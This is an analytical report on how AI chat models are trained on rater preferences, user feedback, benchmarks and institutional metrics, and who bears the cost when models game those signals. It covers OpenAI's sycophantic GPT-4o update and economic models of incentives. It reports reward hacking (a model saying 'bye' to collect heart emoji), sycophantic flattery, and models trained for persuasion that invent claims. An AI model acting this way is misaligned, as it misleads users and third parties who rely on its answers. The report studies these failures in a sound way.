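# Who bears the costs when AI systems are trained to satisfy raters, users and institutional metrics

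## Training signals and the parties they affect

Companies that build AI chat systems train them to score well on some measure of quality, such as the preferences of people paid to compare answers, users' thumbs-up ratings, standard test scores, or the money a system saves the institution that bought it. Each of these stands in for something harder to measure, and a system can raise its score without delivering what the score was supposed to track. When that happens, someone is worse off, often someone who had no say in choosing the measure. Machine-learning research explains how this happens, and economics and law are relevant to who ends up worse off.

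### How a chat model reaches the public

A large language model is first trained to predict how a passage of text continues, which alone makes it a poor assistant. Lambert (2025) illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with only this initial training, produced George W. Bush's name, then text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, gave only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

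Those later stages are called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after it withdrew an over-agreeable update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, describes the process. First comes supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer (the organisation that trains the model) collects ideal responses from people or existing models and trains the new model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning follows. The developer gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and adjusts the model so that responses like the highly rated ones become more likely. The rating is the reward signal, the score that training pushes the model to raise. Because nothing else guides the model at this stage, whoever sets the ratings determines what it is trained to do.

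No company can hire enough people to read every response in a training run. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, gets round this with a second model. Raters, whom the developer or a contractor pays to compare or grade answers, look at pairs of responses and pick the better one. The developer trains a reward model on those picks, and the reward model then does the scoring. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a prediction about the rater:

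$$P(\text{rater prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores for the two responses. Equal scores give each response an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73 percent chance, and a three-point lead about 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' recorded choices, but it does not test whether the raters chose well. Developers usually also subtract a penalty that grows as the chat model drifts from its starting version because, as Lambert explains, unrestrained optimisation can end in repeated text or nonsense.

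Developers normally train a model on several signals at once. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with its Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. It says the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour, but gives no weights with the list. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then trained three versions of a chat model with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on a further signal, the predicted chance that a user would answer with a heart emoji. Developers choose such weights by trying a few settings and examining the resulting models, because no theorem determines the right values.

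Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs question sets on mathematics, coding and chat, and experienced staff spend time talking to the model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch. Finally, OpenAI runs a small A/B test, which gives two versions to different users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The same signal can therefore be used both to train the model and to judge whether the training worked, and a fault that the signal cannot detect has a fair chance of being missed both times.

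### When the score and the goal come apart

A proxy is a measurable substitute for a goal that is hard to measure. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so training uses a rater's choice as a proxy for quality and the reward model's score as a proxy for the rater's choice.

In a hypothetical case, a user asks how long she has to contest a parking fine, and the model drafts two answers. One states that she has 28 days from the date of the ticket. The other says that the deadline is probably 14 days, but that cities differ and the notice should give the date. The correct deadline is 14 days. The rater has only a few minutes and doesn't know the city's rules, so he picks the first answer, which sounds more knowledgeable. After enough choices like this, the reward model gives hesitant answers low scores. Months later, the trained model states a wrong deadline without hedging to another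 user, who misses the real one and has to pay a larger fine. The rater has already been paid, and the developer has a model with a better score.

The evidence that training discourages AI systems from expressing doubt is decent but old and partial. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined models from 2023 and earlier, along with the comparison data behind one open-source reward model. Hedged wording appeared in 5.02 percent of the answers that annotators rejected and 4.47 percent of those they chose, a small gap. The reward model's gap was much wider. In a test on questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86, so it penalised doubt but did not reward emphasis. These figures do not show how often the hedged answers were correct. In a trial with 25 participants, the same study found that people relied on plain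 answers, theKind the reward model scored highest, nearly 90 percent of the time, and looked things up about 90 percent of the time when the answer was hedged.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters marked fewer errors in assertive answers, though people may perceive good answers as more assertive. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that all the reward models tested tended to give higher scores to responses that stated high confidence.

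Gaming a signal, which machine-learning researchers often call reward hacking, means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, whether or not anyone intended it. The heart-emoji experiment by Han and colleagues produced a clear example. Users tend to send a heart as they close a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts used "bye" in 2.8 percent of its responses, compared with 0.72 percent for the version with no weight on them. In some chats it said goodbye at every turn to a user who was typing gibberish. In the live test its rate of hearts rose 28 percent, the best result of the three versions, while its average helpfulness score fell 16 percent.

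A developer may not anticipate this, because a proxy usually works well at first. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, links this to Goodhart's law, in its popular form "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". He describes an experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model to stand in for true human preference. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs and optimised a chat model against only the small ones. The small models' scores kept climbing, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress. The large model's score also rose for a while, then flattened and fell.

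Sycophancy is the form of gaming that matters most for chat products. It means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Both users' thumbs-up ratings and paid raters' comparisons of answers can encourage it. A 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic, cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), found that models of human preference often scored a well-written answer that agreed with a common misconception higher than an accurate one that corrected it.

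### Four kinds of signal

RLHF originally relied on the preferences of paid raters. The developer chooses this signal, including the guidelines on what raters should look for. Raters' judgements are noisier than a single score suggests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The latest of the four reward models it compares matched the annotators' choice in 65 percent of pairs from chats the annotators held themselves, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

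Companies can collect feedback, such as thumbs and emoji, and behaviour, such as whether a person writes back within ten minutes or returns next week, at no extra cost as people use their products. Han and colleagues argue that users are a more authentic source than expert annotators, who may not share ordinary users' priorities. That is a fair point about annotators, but only about 0.1 percent of messages in their data drew a heart, so a small, self-selected group of users supplied the signal for everyone. Nie and colleagues found that users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, which biased the predictions towards long answers. Users also often gave one at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. The team judged such signals unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

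In automatic grading, a program replaces the human scorer. It runs the model's code against a test, or compares the model's final answer with a stored one. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, an engineer's account of his own training runs, contrasts this with RLHF, saying that preference tuning teaches taste against a learned judge, while this method teaches judgement against a program. Benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, also belong in this category, even when a developer uses them only to choose which version to release. The people who write them decide what earns a mark. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the evaluations on several influential leaderboards and found that only WildBench gave even minimal credit for admitting uncertainty. Under right-or-wrong marking, a guess with a one-in-five chance of being right earns a fifth of a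 point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so a developer who wants a high mark has good reason to prefer a model that guesses.

An institution's own metrics are the numbers it uses to decide whether a system is worth having, such as cost saved, cases closed or minutes per call. Even if these metrics are never used in training, they can influence later decisions, such as when an insurer compares two products, sets the threshold at which software flags a claim, or decides whether to renew the contract. If a benefits office counts closed cases, for example, software that rejects every incomplete application will score well, because a case counts as closed when the claimant gives up.

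Nie and colleagues at Meta trained successive versions of a model with the stated goal of increasing engagement. They measured the breadth of engagement (how much of the test week the average user was active) and its depth (how much active users did). A training algorithm cannot optimise these totals directly, so the team trained reward models, mainly on annotators' preferences, and then checked each new version against engagement in a seven-day A/B test. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 to 65 percent for successful versions, but depth of engagement fell by 2.9 percent. The team caught the problem and recommended keeping this rate below 65 percent in future.

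Meta's comparison caught the problem because engagement was what Meta wanted to increase. The comparison would have given no warning if a version had raised engagement but left users worse off. Meta also ran safety checks, but the team's primary indicator of success was the increase in engagement.

### Who chooses, who supplies, who can lose

Six parties recur in this report. The developer trains the model. The deployer uses it on its own customers, staff, patients or claimants. Meta is both developer and deployer because it runs its own chat products. The user types the questions and reads the answers. The rater grades answers for pay. The person a system judges, such as a benefits claimant, may never use the software or know it exists. A third party is someone harmed by a system they did not build, buy or use, such as a relative of a user who acted on bad advice.

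| Signal | Who chooses it | Who supplies it | Who can be hurt when a system games it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters' preferences | Developer | Raters, under the developer's guidelines | Users who rely on persuasive errors; third parties |
| Users' feedback and behaviour | Developer, or the deployer that runs the product | The users who react, and the records of what all users do | Users, including the many who never react; people close to them |
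| Benchmarks and automatic grades | Benchmark authors, and the developer that trains on a grade or selects by it | Question sets, stored answers and grading programs | Deployers and users who choose a model by its score |
| An institution's own metrics | Deployer | The deployer's case files and accounts | People whom the system judges; staff who must answer for the results |

The table leaves out harm to raters from the work itself. Low pay or disturbing material can hurt them even when nobody games the training signals.

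The party that chooses the signal rarely appears in the last column of its row. Economists call such a cost an externality because it falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. That party usually bears some of the cost, however. The woman with the parking fine may cancel her subscription, demand a refund, complain to a regulator or sue, each of which shifts part of her loss to the company that trained the model. The internalised share is the fraction of the harm that the party choosing the signal bears. It would be 100% if the company fully compensated every user in her position, and zero if no one ever traced a missed deadline to a chatbot's answer, in which case the company's accounts would show only the better score.

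How much of the harm each party bears also depends on who can detect and prove it. A deployer that bought a model because of a misleading benchmark has a contract and may have a lawyer. A person whose claim was rejected by an AI system may have neither, and may not know that a system was involved. The question for each kind of training signal is therefore whether the party that chooses it bears any of the harm when it is gamed, and if so, how much and through what channel.

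## Why a company may choose a signal that harms others

A company may train on a faulty signal by mistake and want to correct it once it notices, or it may already know about the fault and keep the signal because it is profitable. Economists studied both situations long before chat models existed, usually with employees rather than software.

### Paying for what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a debate over whether to pay American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Some reformers supported the idea because they expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. A teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, had already given test answers to her geography classes to improve her performance rating.

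In their model, an employer pays a worker who divides limited attention between tasks. A bonus for one task makes time spent on the others more expensive to the worker, so attention shifts towards the bonus. Suppose a school can measure test preparation perfectly and creative teaching not at all. In simplified notation, the best bonus for each unit of test preparation is

$$\alpha = B_1 - d\,B_2$$

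where $B_1$ is the value to the school of a little more test preparation, $B_2$ is the value of a little more creative teaching, and $d$ is the amount of creative teaching that the teacher drops for each unit of preparation added. If these are 10, 8 and one-half, the best bonus is 6. If creative teaching is worth 20, the best bonus is zero, even though the school values test preparation and can measure it without error. The formula also allows for a happier case. When preparing for tests makes creative teaching easier, $d$ is negative and the school should pay more than 10.

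Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to home remodelling. A homeowner can easily see whether the builder finished on time but can't easily measure care, courtesy or good advice. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays a fixed sum and offers no bonus for speed. This works only if the builder is willing to do some careful work without a bonus, as most people are.

A chat model in reinforcement learning has no such habits except those left by its earlier training. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is to give the signal little weight or to stop training early. The penalty Lambert describes for drifting from the model's starting version has some of the same effect.

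*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares contracts with reward signals and points out that both have to turn a goal into something enforceable and lose part of the goal in the process. It judges an AI system by the welfare of the relevant humans, a wider group than the system's designers. In the examples of the school and the remodelled house, the employer or homeowner suffers from the neglected task and so has a reason to reduce the bonus. A developer has less reason to make a similar change when its users suffer instead.

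### Optimising an incomplete list

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask how bad the neglect can get. They assume that people care about $L$ attributes of the world, but that a designer can include only $J < L$ of them in the system's objective. They also assume that resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.

Their example is a site that recommends posts. People value four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the score.

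If a site starts with its two scored attributes at 1 each and its two unscored ones at 7 each, its score is 2 and its total value is 16. Optimising the score helps everyone at first: when all four attributes reach 5, the score is 10 and the total reaches its maximum of 20. With the scored attributes at 7 and the unscored ones at 1, the score is 14 but the total is back to 16. When the unscored attributes reach zero, the score peaks at 14.1, and the total is also 14.1, below the starting 16.

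Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value, because any amount left over could have been given up to raise the score. They also prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete score will eventually push welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. First, for any level of welfare, the states that are both achievable and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

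The theorem establishes that the decline eventually begins, but not how soon, and a developer who stopped at 20 in the example would have done only good. The paper also offers two remedies. One is to prevent the system from changing the omitted attributes, which is hard when nobody can list them. The other is to update the objective periodically so that it covers whatever people currently value most at the margin. This guarantees improvement for a while if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react.

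Developers do revise their signals, as OpenAI did after its over-agreeable update. The designer in this theory wants to stop when the total falls because they care about all four attributes. But a site owner who keeps the advertising revenue and loses nothing when the community suffers would continue.

### What a profit-seeking firm would choose

A small model with invented numbers shows how much depends on who pays. A firm decides how heavily to weight users' approval in training, from $w = 0$, which ignores it, to $w = 1$, which uses little else. Approval makes the product more pleasant, a benefit worth $100w$, all of which the firm collects as revenue. It also makes answers less reliable, which costs users and third parties $150w^2$. Because of the square, the first bit of weight does little damage and the last bit does a lot. The firm pays a share $s$ of the harm, the internalised share.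 Its profit is

$$100w - 150\,s\,w^2$$

Another unit of weight brings in 100 and costs the firm $300sw$, so the firm adds weight until the two are equal, at $w = 1/(3s)$, or until it reaches the maximum of 1.

| Share of harm the firm pays ($s$) | Weight it chooses ($w$) | Revenue | Total harm | Firm's profit | Harm others bear | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0 | 16.7 |
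| 3/4 | 0.44 | 44.4 | 29.6 | 22.2 | 7.4 | 14.8 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 100 | 150 | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 | −50 |

A firm that pays for all the harm chooses the weight that is best for society. If it pays for three-quarters of the harm, society gains slightly less. If it pays for half, the firm earns twice as much as it would by paying in full, and society gains nothing. If it pays for a third, the firm earns 50 and society loses 50. Below a third, the weight is already at its maximum, so reducing the firm's share only moves money from the people harmed to the firm.

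The firm at the bottom of the table fully understands its signal, so better measurement would not change its choice. A higher $s$ would, and liability law is one way to raise it.

The model treats every dollar of revenue as a dollar of real benefit. This is generous, because a user may keep paying out of a habit she regrets, or flattery may win a customer from a rival whose product was just as good. Suppose only half the revenue reflects a real benefit. A firm that pays for all the harm still chooses a weight of one-third, but society now gains nothing, because the real benefit and the harm are both 16.7. The best weight for society is one-sixth, which the firm would choose only if it had to pay twice the harm it caused. If the firm pays one-third of the harm, society loses 100, compared with 50 when all revenue reflects real benefit.

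A company can also give approval too little weight, because many people use chatbots free of charge and get benefits that the company never collects. If the company collects half of a $100w$ benefit and bears half of the harm, the two shortfalls cancel out and it chooses the right weight, one-third. A company that bears only a small share of the harm therefore does not necessarily give approval too much weight.

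### Why customers may not make the firm pay

Customers could raise $s$ by leaving, without help from a court or regulator. But they would have to recognise a bad answer first, and many people consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

Holmstrom and Milgrom noticed a similar divide in construction, where bonuses for finishing on time are common in commercial projects but rare in home remodelling, although delays upset homeowners too. They attribute this to commercial work being more standardised, which lets buyers specify and monitor quality and so makes it safe to reward speed. A bank buying an AI system is in the commercial buyer's position if it can test the system on old cases whose outcomes it knows. The woman with the parking fine, like the homeowner, is less able to check quality, and she may even prefer the worse product, as users in some experiments have preferred sycophantic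 answers.

The firm also bears less of the loss when harm appears late. A user can give a thumbs-up within seconds of reading an answer, but a missed deadline may lead to a fine months later, long after a seven-day A/B test like Meta's has ended. Even if she traces the fine to the chatbot and cancels, the firm loses only her subscription, which may be worth much less. If one harmed user in five cancels, and each cancellation costs the firm half of what the user lost, $s$ is only one-tenth. In the model above, the firm would then choose the maximum weight.

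People's behaviour can also misrepresent what they want. Cooper and Arnao, of Georgetown University's Knight-Georgetown Institute, compare a social media feed to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, though the guest may have been trying to eat better. A platform that measures clicks and watch time makes the same mistake, and because it earns money each time, it has little reason to find out what its users actually want.

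There is decent evidence against the bleakest version of this argument, in which a firm that pays for none of the harm raises $w$ all the way to 1. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, including investing, giving to others and forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then discussed the decision with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. They found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for that was weaker. If customers generally react this way, revenue will start to fall before $w$ reaches 1, and even a firm that pays for none of the harm will stop short of the maximum.

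The ordinary chatbot, however, was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, so the result only shows that people didn't want more sycophancy than this. Yet talking to it moved people away from their initial leanings on average, which suggests that the harm in everyday decisions may be smaller than the invented $150w^2$. Each chat concerned a single decision, so the experiment could not show whether weeks of praise would make a user more attached to a product.

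### Whether competition helps

Adding a rival firm to the model raises $s$, because customers who notice the harm can switch. But approval now also brings the company customers from the rival, and the revenue from them adds nothing to society's total.

Suppose this second effect of competition raises revenue from $100w$ to $150w$, where $w$ is the weight the firm gives the signal, while the real benefit stays at $100w$. A competing firm that bears a share $s$ of the harm then chooses $w = 1/(2s)$, up to the maximum of 1. A monopolist that bears one-third of the harm causes a net loss to society of 50. If competition doubles that share to two-thirds, the weight falls to three-quarters and the loss shrinks to 9.4. If customers can't tell which product is harming them, $s$ stays at one-third and the loss stays at 50. Competition makes things worse if the monopolist already bore two-thirds of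 the harm, because it would have chosen a weight of one-half and produced a net gain to society of 12.5.

Cooper and Arnao blame market concentration for the poor quality of social media. People join the platform their friends use, even if they would prefer another one's design, so a dominant platform is hard to displace. Platforms get their money from advertisers and generally don't charge users, so they design their feeds to hold attention. A feed could instead favour posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of, or use surveys to predict which posts users will be glad to have seen. Cooper and Arnao expect that stronger competition would encourage such designs.

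TikTok is the best counterexample that Cooper and Arnao discuss. It broke into a concentrated market, grew enormously and pushed YouTube and Instagram to imitate it, yet all three still rank posts by predicted engagement. Cooper and Arnao reply that the new designs mainly benefited advertisers and that entry remains difficult. They may be right, but this suggests that the source of revenue matters at least as much as the number of firms. Their argument also applies less well to chatbots, since a person can switch to a new assistant without persuading friends to switch too.

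#### The Moloch's Bargain experiment

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) argue that competition makes AI systems less honest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product listings, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source material.

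For each training item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, then played 20 characters, each of whom chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like. El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of the characters preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the characters' comments. They used the larger GPT-4o to flag unwanted content in the model's outputs. The table gives the percentage of outputs flagged before and after training with text feedback.

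| What GPT-4o flagged | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Figures missing from the source, in campaign statements | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts, in posts | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |
| Figures missing from the source, in posts | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

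Nine of the ten rates went up after training. One pitch for a watch case came to mention a "soft and flexible silicone material" that was not in the product listing. The exception was Llama's posts, which contained far fewer invented figures after training.

The paper's summary makes the effect sound bigger than it is by pairing a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure means that the trained Llama won 56.3 percent of its contests against the untrained version, when an even match would be 50. The deception figure is a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times, and its results varied by more than that. The two figures also come from different training methods. The method that gained 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by 5.7 percent,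 and the one that increased it by 14.0 percent gained 5.9 points. The most convincing result is for Qwen's posts, where the share with invented figures nearly tripled and the three checks agreed closely.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language rose again, by an average of 19.3 percent, and so did misrepresentation, by an average of 18.0 percent. Invented figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Some difference in results is to be expected, because the published sample characters from the first audience are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

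In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, close to the simulated result. They only said which description would make them more likely to buy, so the test does not show how buyers react when the watch case turns out not to be silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might penalise invented claims.

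The experiment's main weakness as evidence in the dispute over competition is that it never varied the number of competitors. Every contest had two messages, and in training the same model wrote both. A monopolist that tuned its advertising to whatever sold best could train a model in the same way. The experiment therefore tests training on an audience's approval, but it does not show whether a market with more firms would lead to more such training.

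#### Related experiments

There is no known direct replication by another team. The closest independent test is *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026). It turned 1,221 historical trials at London's Old Bailey into a game in which one model, acting as prosecutor, had three turns to persuade another, acting as juror, to convict. The prosecutor was supposed to use only the evidence provided. Its reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

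When the juror started out 10 percent confident of guilt, training raised the average shift the smaller prosecutor model produced from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six, and they also became more common in two settings where the model had not trained, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts, but the model was rewarded for persuasion whether or not it was honest. Adding penalties for dishonest methods and guidance on acceptable ones gave the best balance between persuasiveness and honesty. The same model acted as the juror and identified the invented claims, which is a reason for caution about these results.

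This game had no rival persuader, yet dishonesty increased much more clearly than in El and Zou's sales task. This is good evidence that a reward for persuasion can increase dishonesty without competition.

Evidence from simulated markets is more limited. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) classified 12.6 percent of 2,583 emails between competing AI traders as misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. The researchers had done nothing to provoke these emails. Traders were more likely to send them when stocks were low or after receiving one themselves. These findings suggest that pressure and bad examples matter, but the study did not include a less competitive market for comparison, so it can't show what effect competition had.

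Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models on the market, from eight companies. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones, which is evidence against the idea that competition steadily pushes firms towards flattery. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, goes further and argues that the pressure to release new models has given firms strong incentives to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, but less persuasive for harm to third parties, who cannot put pressure on a firm by cancelling a subscription.

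#### When theory favours competition

In the model in *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), competition between firms that offer predictions makes users better off. Each user picks a firm that predicts accurately for her, choosing at random if there are several. A firm gains most from users whom its rivals get wrong, because it doesn't have to share them. As a result, the firms together serve more people well. The model assumes that users can tell which predictions are accurate. By contrast, *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which competition reduced overall welfare even though the individual predictors had improved.

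*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, a user who consults several differently biased models can do as well as with one perfectly aligned model, even if no single provider shares her interests. The main condition is that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own. For example, two financial advisers' biases can offset each other if one earns more when a client buys shares and the other when she buys bonds. But if both earn more when she feels pleased with herself, no weighting of their advice removes the flattery. Competing chatbot companies that all train on users' approval would share a bias in the same way, so adding another such company would not help the user.

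## How companies come to train on user approval

The best-documented case of a company training on its users' approval is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company's post-mortem explains the training and the decision to launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds employees' recollections. New York Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI staff, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared for their jobs. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report, based mostly on unnamed sources, about how OpenAI had trained GPT-4o.

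### Measuring who comes back

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 as a demonstration and planned to shut it down after a month, as Nick Turley, who runs the product, recalled in BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), a podcast interview. Turley, who had previously worked at Dropbox and Instacart, wanted usage data, and in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. He told the New York Times that the tracking was controversial because colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025 retention, the rate at which users come back daily or weekly, had become an important measure of success.

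Users' choices had also become training data. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed a user two responses and asked which was better. People involved in the training told the Journal that OpenAI turned those choices into a signal and trained GPT-4o on it. They called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. It resembles ordinary RLHF, except that the person choosing between the answers is the one who asked the question. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that this arrangement probably produces sycophancy. Users who ask about their own business plans have a stake in whether the plans are brilliant, which a paid rater does not.

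Prerelease versions trained heavily on users' choices were hardly any better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests, according to people who worked on the model. But visitors to LM Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers, liked an anonymous version far more than OpenAI had expected. One person described the effect on ChatGPT's daily users as a "wow" bump. Some staff warned that relying too heavily on users' choices could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

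### The April update

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to its training separately and then combines them into one model. The April version combined changes involving memory, fresher data and feedback. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company does not say what the primary signal measured or how much it was weakened.

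A calculation with invented scores shows how individually harmless changes can add up to this. A user asks about a weak business idea. The primary signal scores a frank answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores the frank answer at 0.4 and the flattering one at 0.9. The model is trained on the weighted average of the two signals.

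| Weight on thumbs | Score of frank answer | Score of flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Suppose the weight on user approval starts at 10 percent and two teams each propose a change that adds 10 points. Each team tests its own change at 20 percent and finds that the frank answer still scores higher than the flattering one. When the company adopts both changes, the weight rises to 30 percent and training begins to reward flattery.

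Memory may have made things worse for some people. OpenAI had seen such cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Lambert points out that memory features are very hard to test because the developer would have to imitate the histories of all kinds of users.

Engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some of its users, and a version known internally as HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the trial liked its answers better and were more likely to return each day. In its post-mortem, OpenAI also wrote that the users who tried the new model seemed to like it and that most of its other tests looked good.

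The doubts came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the Times that HH seemed off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's milder account is that some testers felt the model was slightly off and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The difference matters because it is worse to overrule a specific warning about sycophancy than a vague unease. The employees' account is more specific, but it comes from people readers cannot identify.

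OpenAI's Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, but the company's release process didn't test for it, so there was no measurement to weigh against the good results. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm caused by malicious users, not with flattery of people who ask for an opinion. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

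Complaints began at once. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI found that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

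The model won a trial with users but embarrassed the company within two days of its release, possibly because people in a trial see only their own conversations. Once everyone had the update, they could compare screenshots, and being called a genius meant less when the model had said the same to others, including the soggy cereal man.

OpenAI restored a version from late March known as GG. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved performance in mathematics, science and coding. Its public statement that GG was more balanced may still be accurate, since HH was so sycophantic. Restoring GG preserved those gains for OpenAI and its coding users but left the remaining risk with people who came to ChatGPT for reassurance.

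### Mistake or strategy

Lambert attributes the sycophancy of OpenAI's model to a training and evaluation error, though many respected people in AI thought the company had done it on purpose and reversed course only because of the backlash. Nearly all of the company's hundreds of measurements looked good, and researchers are used to trusting measurements over hunches. Longer conversations also cost OpenAI money, and people who lead this kind of training at several companies had told Lambert that they weren't thinking about retention at all.

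He suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that GPT-4o could too easily get high scores from it. He is inferring this from the post-mortem, which doesn't describe the mechanism in that much detail. A thumbs-down usually comes from frustration and has a clear meaning, but he has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up.

Lambert is probably right about intent, but the people training the model did not need to think about retention for it to influence the result. If they produce several versions for other reasons and the company releases the one that users return to most, it has selected for retention. The employees' account of HH fits this description, and the post-mortem lists usage patterns among the things OpenAI compares in such trials.

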